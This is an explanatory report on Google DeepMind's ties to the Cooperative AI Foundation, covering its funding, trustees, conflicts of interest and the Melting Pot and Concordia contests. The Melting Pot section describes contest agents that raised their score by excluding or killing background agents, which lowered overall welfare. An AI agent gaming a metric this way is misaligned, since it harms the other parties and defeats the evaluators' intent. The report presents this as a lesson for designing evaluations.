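# Google DeepMind's ties to the Cooperative AI Foundation

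## How the Foundation began and who paid for it

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, with its main office in London. The Cooperative AI Foundation (the Foundation) is a British charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. The two organisations are separate, but DeepMind researchers serve as trustees of the Foundation, who are legally responsible for running it, and as advisers, who do not have that responsibility. The Foundation has also run research contests on software that DeepMind built. In June 2026, the two joined other funders in a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, which DeepMind announced in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

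Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems better at helping people and machines reach outcomes that are good for all of them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from driving. A car in heavy traffic needs to cross several lanes. A second driver is willing to leave a gap, but only if the first car keeps moving across and does not stay in the lane ahead. Both drivers want to avoid a crash and get home, but each would also rather be in front, and the second driver cannot be sure that the first will clear the lane. This is a mixed-motive situation, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so cooperation benefits both but is hard to secure. A self-driving car that could make a believable promise to clear the lane would get across with little inconvenience to anyone.

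DeepMind has built two pieces of software for studying such situations. Melting Pot is a suite of game-like worlds in which researchers test whether trained agents cooperate with partners they have never met. Concordia is an open-source program in which agents that run on language models act in a text world, and another model, the "game master", determines the results of their actions.

### Two papers

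The case for treating cooperative AI as its own field came largely from researchers at DeepMind. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists eight authors, six of them affiliated only with DeepMind: Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel. Kate Larson was affiliated with both DeepMind and the University of Waterloo in Canada. The first author, Allan Dafoe, was then at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI and joined DeepMind later. The group wrote a first draft in August 2019 and finished the paper in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

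They objected that AI research had concentrated on games in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Its famous successes, in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, were in games of this kind, where the players have no reason to cooperate. Researchers had a good reason to start there, since in a two-player game of this kind the strategy with the best guaranteed result is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it efficiently. But such games are rare. If two players have two moves each, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority of them the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player usually gives at least two of the three a reason to team up.

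Dafoe and colleagues also used keywords to sort papers on interacting agents by the kind of situation studied, then counted citations to each kind. Machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers directed around 10 to 15% of their citations in this area to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other research on multi-agent systems. Keywords are a rough way to sort papers, as the group acknowledged, and citation counts cannot show that the neglected problems deserved more attention. The counts do support the narrower claim that machine learning focused on conflict more than neighbouring fields did.

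As a remedy, they proposed work on four capabilities that a self-driving car would need. It has to understand others, for instance by noticing that a pedestrian looking at a phone has not seen the car. It has to communicate, which includes understanding a police officer's wave. It has to make commitments, as in the lane change. The fourth, institutions, covers the rules drivers operate under, such as a congestion charge that leaves most of them better off.

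The paper also separates cooperative AI from alignment, the effort to make an AI system's preferences match what people intend. Alignment concerns the "vertical" relation between a machine and the person it serves, while cooperative AI takes each party's preferences as given and concerns the "horizontal" relations among several parties, none of whom has priority. The distinction matters because two perfectly obedient AI negotiators, each serving its own client, could still lead their clients into a ruinous stand-off.

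The second paper, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", was shorter and had a wider audience. *Nature* published it as a commentary on 4 May 2021. Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel, who had co-written the 2020 paper, wrote it with Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on governance and computer science, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The 2020 paper listed Bachrach, Larson and Graepel at DeepMind, and Hadfield and Horvitz appear in its acknowledgements.

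Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, summed up the argument as a call to build systems that promote "mutually beneficial joint action" in place of autonomous systems, which researchers typically develop in settings without other agents. Larson's department gave a fuller account in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021). AI assistants and recommendation algorithms already dealt with billions of people a day while understanding little about them, and systems that engage badly with people could do serious damage on the roads, in financial markets and in personal relationships. Larson and her colleagues thought cooperative intelligence, the ability to promote joint action that benefits everyone taking part, was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research.

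The case for a new funder depends on the claim that cooperative skill will not arise as a by-product of general progress in AI. If it did, a charity devoted to it would have little to add. The commentary announced such a charity, as the Foundation noted on its launch website. The 2020 paper gave readers a web address for continuing the conversation, and that address now belongs to the Foundation.

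### The $15 million

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed $15 million to the Foundation. In a short statement on the Foundation's early website, which still called the charity "forthcoming", the Center said that it enables and coordinates research into better lives for future generations, and it endorsed the Foundation's mission. The Center did not say in the statement why it chose cooperation over other causes that might help future generations.

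None of this founding money came from Google. By then, DeepMind had contributed ideas and the working time of the researchers who wrote them down.

The funder has since changed its name twice. The *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* names the Foundation's donor as Polaris Ventures, and the 2024 report names Macroscopic Ventures. The Foundation's website credits the original $15 million to Macroscopic, and the *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives that as the Center's current name. Polaris's place in the sequence follows from the accounts, which report a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris in 2023 and one of $11.4 million from Macroscopic in 2024. These are the same sum at about $1.27 to the pound, roughly the exchange rate at the time.

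That leaves a gap between $11.4 million and $15 million, which earlier donations may explain. The Foundation recorded about £2.84 million (some $3.5 million) in donations up to the end of 2022. Adding this to the $11.4 million gives almost exactly $15 million. The four-year commitment may therefore have been the unspent part of the original pledge, set out as a schedule. This inference assumes that the early donations came from the same funder and that the four years began in 2023.

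### A company, then a charity

Companies House's *Company Overview* dates the Foundation's incorporation to 30 June 2021, eight weeks after the *Nature* commentary. It is a company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders to receive profits. The Charity Commission's *Governance* page dates its registration as a charity to 12 December 2022. By then it had already given £241,779 in grants in the accounting year that ended in June 2022. Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz were among the five founding trustees.

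The Foundation's annual accounts show a small organisation with one dominant source of income. The accounts to December 2022 cover only six months, because the Foundation moved its financial year-end from June to December.

| Period | Income | Spending | Grants within spending | Main donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to 30 June 2022 | £418,725 | £292,021 | £241,779 | No name in the financial tables |
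| Six months to 31 December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £12,750 | No name in the financial tables |
| Year to 31 December 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £1,811,577 | Polaris Ventures |
| Year to 31 December 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,731,887 | £1,028,238 | Macroscopic Ventures |

Over these three and a half years the Foundation took in £7.18 million and spent £4.46 million, about 70% of it on grants. Income jumped at the end of 2022 partly because charities record a grant when they become entitled to it. Of the £2.42 million recorded for that half-year, £2.26 million had not yet arrived by the end of December.

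In 2023 Polaris gave all of the £1,948,409 the Foundation received in donations, which made up 99% of its income. In 2024 the trustees reported $3.0 million from Macroscopic, which at that year's exchange rate is nearly all of the £2,360,012 in donations. Most of the rest was funding for events. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* page lists no income from government grants or contracts in any of these periods.

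Any influence that comes with funding the Foundation therefore belonged to its Swiss funder, Macroscopic. Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer there, also became a trustee of the Foundation in June 2025. The accounts are a poor guide to help in kind, however. Senior researchers reviewed grant applications as volunteers, and the Foundation's contests used software that DeepMind had developed at its own expense, but neither contribution appears as a donation.

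The Foundation has also filed accounts up to 31 December 2025, according to the *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry in a directory of British companies. The Charity Commission's published figures go up to 2024.

### What the money is for

Open Charities' *Cooperative AI Foundation* page lists the charity's two legal objects, the purposes on which it may spend. One is to advance education and research, with a focus on cooperative intelligence in AI systems. The other is to protect public safety and health by promoting the safe "use, development and regulation" of AI, which makes safe AI regulation a formal purpose of a charity with close ties to an AI developer.

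The Foundation says its mission is to back research that should make advanced AI better at cooperating, in ways that benefit everyone. "Advanced" covers today's best systems, the more powerful ones that may arrive over the next 10 to 20 years, and the networks of people and organisations around them. The Foundation acknowledges that researchers have yet to define the skills involved in cooperative intelligence. Nobody can yet measure those skills well, so it is hard for a funder to judge whether a grant has improved them.

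The Foundation chooses projects using three tests that are common among philanthropic organisations: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Work is important if it is likely to help people build more cooperative AI systems, so a result that matters a great deal within its own academic field may not qualify. It is tractable if researchers have a good chance of making progress, and neglected if it probably wouldn't happen without the Foundation's support. The Foundation gives the example of a problem that several groups are knowingly racing to solve, where the answer may be valuable but will arrive without the charity's help. Neglectedness is especially relevant because so many of the field's founders worked for a wealthy company. A project that DeepMind would staff and pay for itself should therefore score badly.

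Another principle is differential progress. Because cooperative skills can also do harm, the aim is to advance abilities that help cooperation faster than those that serve coercion or deception equally well. This is difficult because an agent that can commit itself to honouring an agreement can also commit itself to carrying out a threat. In traffic, the car that can promise to clear the lane could also commit itself never to brake, forcing everyone else out of the way. Similarly, understanding what other agents want and believe helps both partners and manipulators.

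Dafoe and colleagues had already looked for abilities that favour cooperation. One candidate was cheap talk, messages that use no resources and bind nobody, because an agent that keeps losing by listening can stop. Another was joint commitment, as in a legal contract, which may be less useful for making threats than a commitment one party makes alone. They offered both as research questions, without evidence that either would work among AI systems.

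They also gave reasons to expect that cooperative skill does more good than harm overall, provided the gains are large and widely shared. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, whereas gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, just as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched. They thought history supported this view, since larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than small parasitic ones, from the first multicellular organisms to modern states. The argument is weakest for coercion that destroys things, where it relies on deterrence to keep the peace. It also depends heavily on the gains being widely shared, so it doesn't cover a case where one company improves its own agents' cooperative skills and keeps the methods to itself, which could leave outsiders worse off.

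## DeepMind staff among the trustees and advisers

Google gave none of the Foundation's founding money, so DeepMind's clearest way to influence the charity is through its own staff. In May 2026, two of the Foundation's six listed trustees, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, had posts at DeepMind, as did three of its seven listed advisers.

### What trustees and advisers can do

According to the Charity Commission, the trustees of an English charity control its work and management on behalf of the people it exists to help. The Foundation's trustees set its strategy, approve its main policies, appoint its executives and fix their pay. They also make the final decision on grants above a threshold. In 2023 the threshold was £200,000, and the executives decided on smaller grants. By the following year's accounts the Foundation had lowered it to £50,000, which gave the board a bigger part in grantmaking.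 The three universities that received grants in 2024 each got between £169,401 and £276,001, well above the new threshold. The trustees are volunteers and took no pay or expenses in either year.

Advisers have no vote on the board, but they can affect which projects get money. In 2024 advisers and other senior researchers from outside the Foundation sat on a committee that recommended grants to the trustees. The Foundation wanted their expertise and hoped to avoid concentrating power in a few people. In the Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, published in December 2024, Cecilia Elena Tilli, its associate director for research and grants, wrote that this arrangement gave most of the decision-making power to outsiders who had other priorities and were not directly accountable for the results, and that the committee's membership changed from round to round. For 2025 the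 Foundation gave its own staff the job of making recommendations. Advisers would review the shortlist and the proposed decisions, and could add their own recommendations. This reduced the power of any DeepMind researcher on the committee, although Tilli gave consistency and accountability as the reasons and did not mention conflicts of interest.

Trustees must decide only on the basis of what is best for their charity. The Charity Commission's *Identifying and managing conflicts of interest in a charity (CC29)* defines a conflict of interest as a case where the charity's interests clash, or may clash, with those of a trustee or of people and organisations connected to the trustee. Some conflicts are financial, because the trustee or someone close to them stands to gain money. Others are conflicts of loyalty, in which an obligation to another person or organisation could sway the trustee's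 judgement (Reading Borough Council, *Guidance for charity trustees*). A trustee who works for DeepMind and votes on a project with DeepMind would usually have a conflict of loyalty, even if they vote purely on the merits, because the test is whether the outside loyalty could influence the decision (Charity Commission, *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in charities*, 2026).

People with a conflict of interest can still be trustees. Normally the trustee declares the conflict and stays out of the discussion and the vote, and the board records what it did. If a conflict is serious, for example because it affects most of the board or the decision involves significant money or risk, the Charity Commission says in *Manage a conflict of interest in your charity* that the trustees should consider changing the plan, appointing more people who have no conflict, or asking the conflicted trustee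 to resign. In very high-risk cases they may need the Commission's authorisation. The Commission warned in its 2022 guide, *Conflicts of interest*, that a decision affected by a conflict may be invalid or open to challenge. It revised that guidance in April 2026 without changing trustees' legal duties, according to rradar, a law firm.

### The board since 2021

The Foundation named five prospective trustees on its early website in 2021. All five joined the board, which did not change until March 2025. Over the next seven months, two of the five left, three new trustees joined, and Gillian Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair.

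| Trustee | Employer or post | On the board |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind | From June 2021; chair until 14 May 2025 |
| Gillian Hadfield | Johns Hopkins University | From June 2021; chair from 15 May 2025 |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | From June 2021; records differ for May 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | June 2021 to 1 March 2025 |
| Ruairi Donnelly | Not given in the Foundation's lists | June 2021 to 6 June 2025 |
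| Audrey Tang | Taiwan's cyber ambassador | From 15 May 2025 |
| Jesse Clifton | Macroscopic Ventures, the main donor | From 6 June 2025 |
| Thore Graepel | Google DeepMind and University College London | From 2 October 2025 |

The number of trustees from DeepMind rose from one to two in 2025. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors, left the board that year. But the role of chair, the most senior seat, passed from a DeepMind employee to an academic.

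It is unclear whether Horvitz is still a trustee. Endole, a company-data service, still listed him as a director in November 2025, and the Foundation's own website listed him in May 2026. But that same month, Open Charities' copy of the charity register listed only five trustees, and he was not among them. Charities update the register themselves, so his absence could reflect a resignation or a clerical error. If Horvitz has left, two of the five trustees work for DeepMind, and none of the other three works for an AI developer.

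Four of the six trustees, Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz and Graepel, also co-wrote the 2021 *Nature* commentary that set out the charity's founding argument. Their majority on the board may shape the charity's choices as much as the trustees' employers do. The other two trustees are Clifton and Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister.

### Dafoe and Graepel

Dafoe was the first author of both founding papers and chaired the Foundation for almost four years. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, he was a professor at Yale before 2016, where he studied peace among great powers and how far reputation and honour lead states to fight. He then founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford and later became an independent nonprofit.

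Dafoe's public profiles give no date for his move from Oxford to DeepMind, but they show that his job there has changed. His profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes him as leading DeepMind's Long-term Strategy and Governance Team. The Oxford Martin School lists him as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, "frontier" meaning the most capable AI systems. His most recent title, on GovAI's *Team* page in November 2026, is Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. In May 2026, the Foundation's website still listed him as a senior staff research scientist and GovAI's president. GovAI now lists him as an affiliate and former director, and he is not on its board.

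The newer title matters for conflicts of interest because a senior director of strategy and governance probably has a good deal to do with how DeepMind responds to regulation and outside criticism, while a research scientist may have little to do with either. The Foundation's legal purposes include promoting the safe regulation of AI.

Graepel also co-wrote both papers. During an earlier period at DeepMind, he worked on AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. He later left for Altos Labs, which studies how to rejuvenate cells to reverse disease, and led its work on computational science and AI. *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) describes him as having "recently returned" to DeepMind, so he was back by October 2025. He leads a team there working on "post-AGI futures", the period after AI matches the full range of human abilities. He also holds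 a part-time chair in machine learning at University College London.

Graepel joined the board in October 2025, so he was not yet a trustee when the Foundation organised its 2023 and 2024 contests on DeepMind software. Dafoe chaired the board during both contests. Both men were trustees by the time of the joint research fund in June 2026.

### Advisers and staff

The Foundation lists only DeepMind posts for two of its advisers, research scientist Joel Leibo and staff research engineer Edward Hughes. Both co-wrote the 2020 paper and gave talks in the Foundation's first seminar series in 2022. Natasha Jaques is a senior research scientist at DeepMind and an assistant professor at the University of Washington. The list still gives Dafoe's old title, so some of these posts may also be out of date.

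The other four advisers are Noam Brown of OpenAI, Jakob Foerster of Oxford, Kate Larson of Waterloo, and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Larson had a DeepMind affiliation in 2020, but the Foundation now lists only her university post.

An adviser's university post can create a more direct conflict than a job at DeepMind, because universities receive most of the Foundation's grants and DeepMind is not among the recipients in 2023 or 2024. Carnegie Mellon received £308,855 in 2023. The University of Washington received £176,713 that year and £233,416 in 2024. The Foundation's accounts do not list the researchers behind these grants, so Conitzer and Jaques may not have been involved.

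People have moved between the Foundation and the organisations around it, but there is little sign that its staff regularly move to DeepMind. Clifton, whose affiliations included the Foundation when he spoke at one of its seminars in March 2022, now works for its main donor. Lewis Hammond, the Foundation's research director, and Dafoe are both affiliates of GovAI. Chandler Smith, a research analyst who worked on the Foundation's Concordia contest, was still with the charity in November 2026, when it listed him for a seminar with both the Foundation and Oxford as his affiliations.

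Hammond and David Norman, the managing director, had led the Foundation's staff jointly since late 2023. In September 2026 the Foundation announced that Brigit Goebelbecker would take over in October as its first chief executive (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). Goebelbecker had spent two years on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds.

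The job advertisement for this appointment, *Chief Executive Officer*, told candidates to expect a series of interviews with trustees and then a meeting with the full board. If the Foundation kept to that plan, Dafoe and Graepel helped to choose the new chief executive. The person chosen came from an employer that examines AI companies' products, and a board trying to protect DeepMind from scrutiny would be unlikely to pick someone with that background. The new chief executive is also responsible for finding a wider range of funders, each of which could bring interests of its own.

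### The worry about independence

The case for worrying about the Foundation's independence depends on four claims: that DeepMind employees have a say in its decisions, that they have reasons to favour their employer, that some of the decisions affect DeepMind, and that the charity's safeguards are too weak to stop that loyalty from influencing the result. If all four are true, the Foundation might choose DeepMind's software over better alternatives or avoid research that reflects badly on DeepMind's products. The argument is based on the board's structure rather than on any documented incident.

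The two trustees who work at DeepMind have a say in decisions but cannot outvote the three or four others. They could still have more influence than their two votes give them, since both are founders of the field and colleagues may defer to them on technical questions.

It is also fair to assume that the DeepMind staff feel some loyalty to their employer, and charity law is based on the same assumption. But Dafoe and Graepel have a competing reason to protect the Foundation, because they spent years arguing that cooperative AI should be its own field. The Foundation would be less useful to that cause if other researchers saw it as an arm of DeepMind.

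Several of the Foundation's decisions affect DeepMind, including the choice of software for its contests. The Foundation has used DeepMind's software twice. The choice alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because the laboratory that had worked longest on these problems may also have had the most suitable software ready.

The best available evidence, however, suggests that the Foundation has pushed for more scrutiny of AI developers. In 2024, while Dafoe was chair, it joined the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, including Google. It pressed for the code to cover multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, and it reports that later drafts included most of its additions. This gave developers more risks to consider. But this is a single case, reported by the Foundation itself, and it concerned the whole industry rather than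 any particular DeepMind product.

Softer treatment of DeepMind would be difficult to detect. The Foundation funded three of the just over 350 applications it received in 2024. If it had rejected a critical study of DeepMind's models, that rejection would have looked like all the others. The Foundation also has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies whoever sits on its board, because in its 2023 plans it hoped to work with them on evaluating how well their systems cooperate.

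The Foundation's safeguards against conflicts of interest are hard to judge. The Charity Commission's register shows that it has a policy on trustees' conflicts, but it does not appear to have published the text or any record of a trustee withdrawing from a decision. In its accounts for 2023 and 2024, the Foundation reported no related-party transactions, meaning dealings with people or organisations closely tied to those who run it, and in 2024 its auditors checked whether that disclosure was complete. This is good evidence that trustees were not directing the charity's money to themselves or to businesses they control.

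Under British accounting rules, a trustee's employer does not normally count as a related party just because the trustee works there. The Foundation could therefore name DeepMind as its partner in the 2023 contest and correctly report no related-party transactions in the same accounts, even if a trustee had a conflict of loyalty.

A published record would be most useful for the joint research fund. The Foundation had two DeepMind employees on its board when it agreed to a call for proposals with DeepMind and other funders. The call was worth up to $10 million, more than three times the Foundation's 2024 income. The decision plausibly meets the Charity Commission's description of a serious conflict, one that involves significant money. The remedy could have been simply for Dafoe and Graepel to leave the room while the other trustees decided.

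## Workshops and contests run together

DeepMind and the Foundation co-sponsored a workshop at NeurIPS in 2021 and contests there in 2023 and 2024. These were their most visible work together until the joint fund of 2026. Dafoe and colleagues had also finished their 2020 paper for NeurIPS.

### The NeurIPS workshops

The first Cooperative AI workshop took place online on 12 December 2020, almost five months before the *Nature* commentary announced the Foundation. Its programme, *Workshop* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), lists nine organisers. Of these, Graepel, Bachrach and Larson worked at DeepMind, and Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz and Amodei became trustees of the Foundation the following year. Graepel and Dafoe presented *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and William Isaac, another DeepMind researcher, spoke about whether cooperation could make AI fairer. The Foundation's page about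 the event lists DeepMind as one of three sponsors, with the Partnership on AI and Knowledge 4 All, a British machine-learning nonprofit.

The Foundation had been set up by the second workshop, on 14 December 2021, which it sponsored with DeepMind. The call for papers, *NEURIPS 2021 WORKSHOP*, lists five organisers, of whom only Edward Hughes worked at DeepMind. The others were Natasha Jaques of Google Brain (then a separate Google laboratory) and Berkeley, Jakob Foerster of Oxford, and Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown of Facebook. The Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* page lists Jaques and Bullard as working at DeepMind, but neither did at the time. The schedule lists Dafoe at DeepMind, so he had joined the company by then.

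The workshop's two themes were how to give AI systems reasons to cooperate and how agents that already have those reasons can coordinate. The organisers also offered to pair junior researchers with senior mentors who would comment on their papers. One accepted paper, from a DeepMind team, introduced Hidden Agenda, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly acting against the group. Google DeepMind later added the game to Melting Pot, according to its *Releases* page. Five of the paper's authors went on to help run the Foundation's contests.

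The Foundation lists no NeurIPS workshop after 2021 on its *Events* page. Its next events at the conference were the contests.

### What each side gave to the contests

| | Melting Pot, 2023 | Concordia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 9: four from DeepMind, two from the Foundation | 14: seven from DeepMind, three from the Foundation |
| Software | DeepMind's Melting Pot | DeepMind's Concordia, with Google's Gemma 2 model |
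| Prizes | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Travel grants offered | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Computing credits offered | Up to $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Computing support reported as received | No figure published | $33,000 |

The Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* and *Concordia Contest 2024* pages give the sums on offer and list both DeepMind and the Foundation as sponsors. Neither has published how they divided the costs, although the Foundation also gave MIT a grant of $134,175 for the 2023 contest. The Foundation's March 2025 account of the second contest, *Concordia Contest*, credits the $33,000 of computing support to DeepMind's co-sponsorship but does not explain why this was less than the $50,000 on offer. Contestants may have claimed less than the full amount.

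DeepMind's bigger contribution was its software and the time of its staff, who made up nearly half the organisers in 2023 and half in 2024. Several of the contests' outside advisers also advised the Foundation. The staff links may have grown since. The March 2025 account gives Oxford and DeepMind as the affiliations of Chandler Smith, the Foundation's first-listed organiser in 2024. He was still with the Foundation in November 2026, so he may have held both posts at once.

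### Melting Pot, 2023

Melting Pot separates agents from their world, called the substrate, which consists of a layout, objects and rules. Contestants train focal agents on a substrate, and the organisers then place some of them in the same substrate with background agents they did not encounter in training. A scenario specifies the substrate, the set of background agents, and the number of focal and background agents.

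In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority. Testing both matters because a strategy that works for one agent can fail when everyone adopts it. In Clean Up, one of the contest's substrates, players collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. A visitor that doesn't clean can still collect plenty of apples if the residents do, but the apples soon run out if most of the players don't clean. Contestants did not know in advance how many of their agents would be in a scenario, so they could not build agents specialized for one mode.

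The other three substrates were a harvest game that calls for bargaining and shared conventions, a territory game in which players have to resist attacking their neighbours, and a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The games had between seven and 16 players, who saw only the part of the world near them.

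The test depended on background agents behaving in recognisable ways. Designers trained them with rewards for particular actions, then combined those actions using simple scripts. One agent in Clean Up, for example, cleaned only when others were cleaning. The designers ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected any that did not behave as intended.

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe how the organisers scored entries. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. If a scenario has m focal agents with expected returns R₁ to Rₘ, their average is:

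R̄ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

The organisers averaged this over many episodes, scenarios and substrates, then rescaled it against published baseline results:

score = (R̄ − W) / (B − W)

W is the worst baseline result and B is the best, so a score of 1.0 equals the best published baseline. Neither formula includes the background agents' returns.

More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. During development, 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios and could inspect the background agents' code. For the final, 23 teams chose entries, which the organisers ran on 51 scenarios that contestants had not been able to study. However, teams had received scores on 12 of these during a ten-day practice phase and could adjust their agents in response. Eight of the 23 teams had final scores above 1.0.

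The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. Its designers wrote a separate set for each substrate, including a method for finding routes and ways to avoid other players' attacks. Because people can understand these games fairly easily, the designers could watch their agents play, spot a weakness and adjust the rules. Trivedi and colleagues thought trained agents might have had the advantage in worlds with more complicated rules.

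The rules could also distinguish focal agents from background agents, which exposed a serious flaw in the score. In one recorded episode of the territory game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. More generally, teams whose agents earned high returns often left the background agents with low ones, and the problem was worst among hand-coded entries.

A hypothetical example shows why this raised scores. Suppose two focal agents and one background agent share a territory and collect 10 each. If the focal agents exclude the background agent, they collect 14 each and it collects 0. The focal agents' average return rises from 10 to 14, but the total for all three falls from 30 to 28. Exclusion would rank higher in the contest, even though the organisers defined social welfare as the sum of everyone's returns.

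They had tried to avoid this by choosing scenarios in which agents could achieve their goals while promoting social welfare. But agents that can do well by cooperating may still do better by other means.

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons from the results:

- They had expected contestants to submit agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, and assumed such agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents. They had not allowed for people writing rules that did.
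- Ranking teams on each substrate separately would have stopped them from winning through a few strong results. The top two teams excelled in some substrates and did very badly in others.
- Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than a single score.

The invented example also illustrates the last lesson. Nash welfare, which multiplies the returns together, would fall from 1,000 to 0 after the exclusion. A Rawlsian measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the worst-off agent and would fall from 10 to 0. Both would penalise the exclusion much more than the simple total does.

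The eight scores above 1.0 therefore show that teams got better at earning returns for their own agents among unfamiliar agents. They are weaker evidence that cooperation improved, especially for the hand-coded winner. The organisers also suspected that the held-out scenarios were too similar to the public ones. DeepMind later found setup errors in two contest scenarios. One used the wrong background agent, and the other duplicated an existing scenario. With so many scenarios, these errors probably made little difference to the overall result.

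DeepMind also got new scenarios, background agents and results from the contest. It added them to its public Melting Pot software in June and July 2024, where other researchers could use them.

### Concordia, 2024

Concordia replaces Melting Pot's coloured grids with written English. In the contest's haggling game, for example, an agent might write an offer of three coins for some apples. The game master works out what happens next and sends the players written observations. According to *Doing Things with Words* (2025), it also tracks facts that must stay consistent, such as the time or who owns what. Each agent stores its observations in memory and draws on them when choosing its next action.

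Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the contest's five substrates:

- **Haggling:** merchants negotiate over the price of fruit.
- **Pub Coordination:** friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, although a pub may close unexpectedly.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers gain higher wages if enough of them strike, but each can earn money by working while the others strike.
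- **State Formation:** two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance that their own residents will accept.
- **Reality Show:** contestants talk, then choose their moves in a series of small games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

The organisers kept the resident and visitor modes but set a stricter aim than in 2023. They wanted scenarios in which an agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. Agents could gain in the short term by acting selfishly, but this typically lowered their own final returns. Some test scenarios also included uncooperative background agents, to see whether entries could avoid being exploited.

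Every entry ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model with nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Contestants wrote only the code around the model, which controlled what it remembered, what questions it answered and how it reached a decision. The organisers also limited how often an agent could call the model at each step. These rules stopped richer teams from buying an advantage. The organisers said they chose Gemma over Llama and Mistral models because it performed best for its cost. DeepMind's role makes the choice of a Google model worth noting, but the contest's small budget was a good reason to use a cheap model.

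The contest had 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. The mean score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Results varied widely, and the average approached 0.9 in one scenario.

Before the contest began, the organisers labelled each substrate with the skills they thought it required, so they could not have fitted the labels to the results. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents needed to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed most from the organisers' preset "rational agent" in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which the report also calls norm enforcement. With only five substrates, however, a label may partly reflect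 other features that made a game difficult.

The Foundation reported that 15 entries beat its best baseline, the rational agent, but Smith and colleagues found that only five did significantly better. Both counts can be right. The contest ranked entries by Elo, a rating system used in chess that compares competitors in pairs. Fifteen entries rated above the rational agent's 1,477, but the fifteenth had only 1,480. Under the usual Elo formula, a three-point lead means winning about 50.4% of comparisons, which is practically a tie. Smith and colleagues' separate statistical analysis accounted for chance and for differences between scenarios, so five is the better measure of how many entries clearly improved on the baseline.

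The final also showed how much a ranking can depend on an agent's partners. The five best entries played one another and the rational agent. An entry by Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, rose from fourth place to first. The entry that had led the earlier round came last, below the rational agent.

Smith and colleagues gave several reasons for caution. Participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the evaluation, which suggests that they had fitted their designs too closely to the practice scenarios. The evaluation used only 14 held-out scenarios, all in text, and Gemma sometimes failed to produce relevant output. Because the contest used only one model, the organisers could not tell how much of the weakness came from the agents' designs and how much from the model.

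DeepMind also changed the software during the contest. In mid-November 2024, shortly before final entries were due, it fixed a fault that had prevented some players from seeing the outcomes of certain steps, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*, a copy of the software's release notes. The final evaluation used a later version, so the fault is more likely to have affected contestants' preparation than their final scores.

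### Newer models and Concordia 2.0

The Melting Pot entries did not use today's language-model agents, and the Concordia entries used a small model from 2024. Neither sponsor appears to have published a rerun of its contest with the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so the mean of 0.426 is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Researchers have kept using Concordia, though often to simulate people rather than rank agents. *Doing Things with Words* used it to study how language models simulate reasoning about other minds. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used it to recreate the conditions of psychology experiments, still with Gemma 2. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) describes a web tool that lets people run Concordia without writing code.

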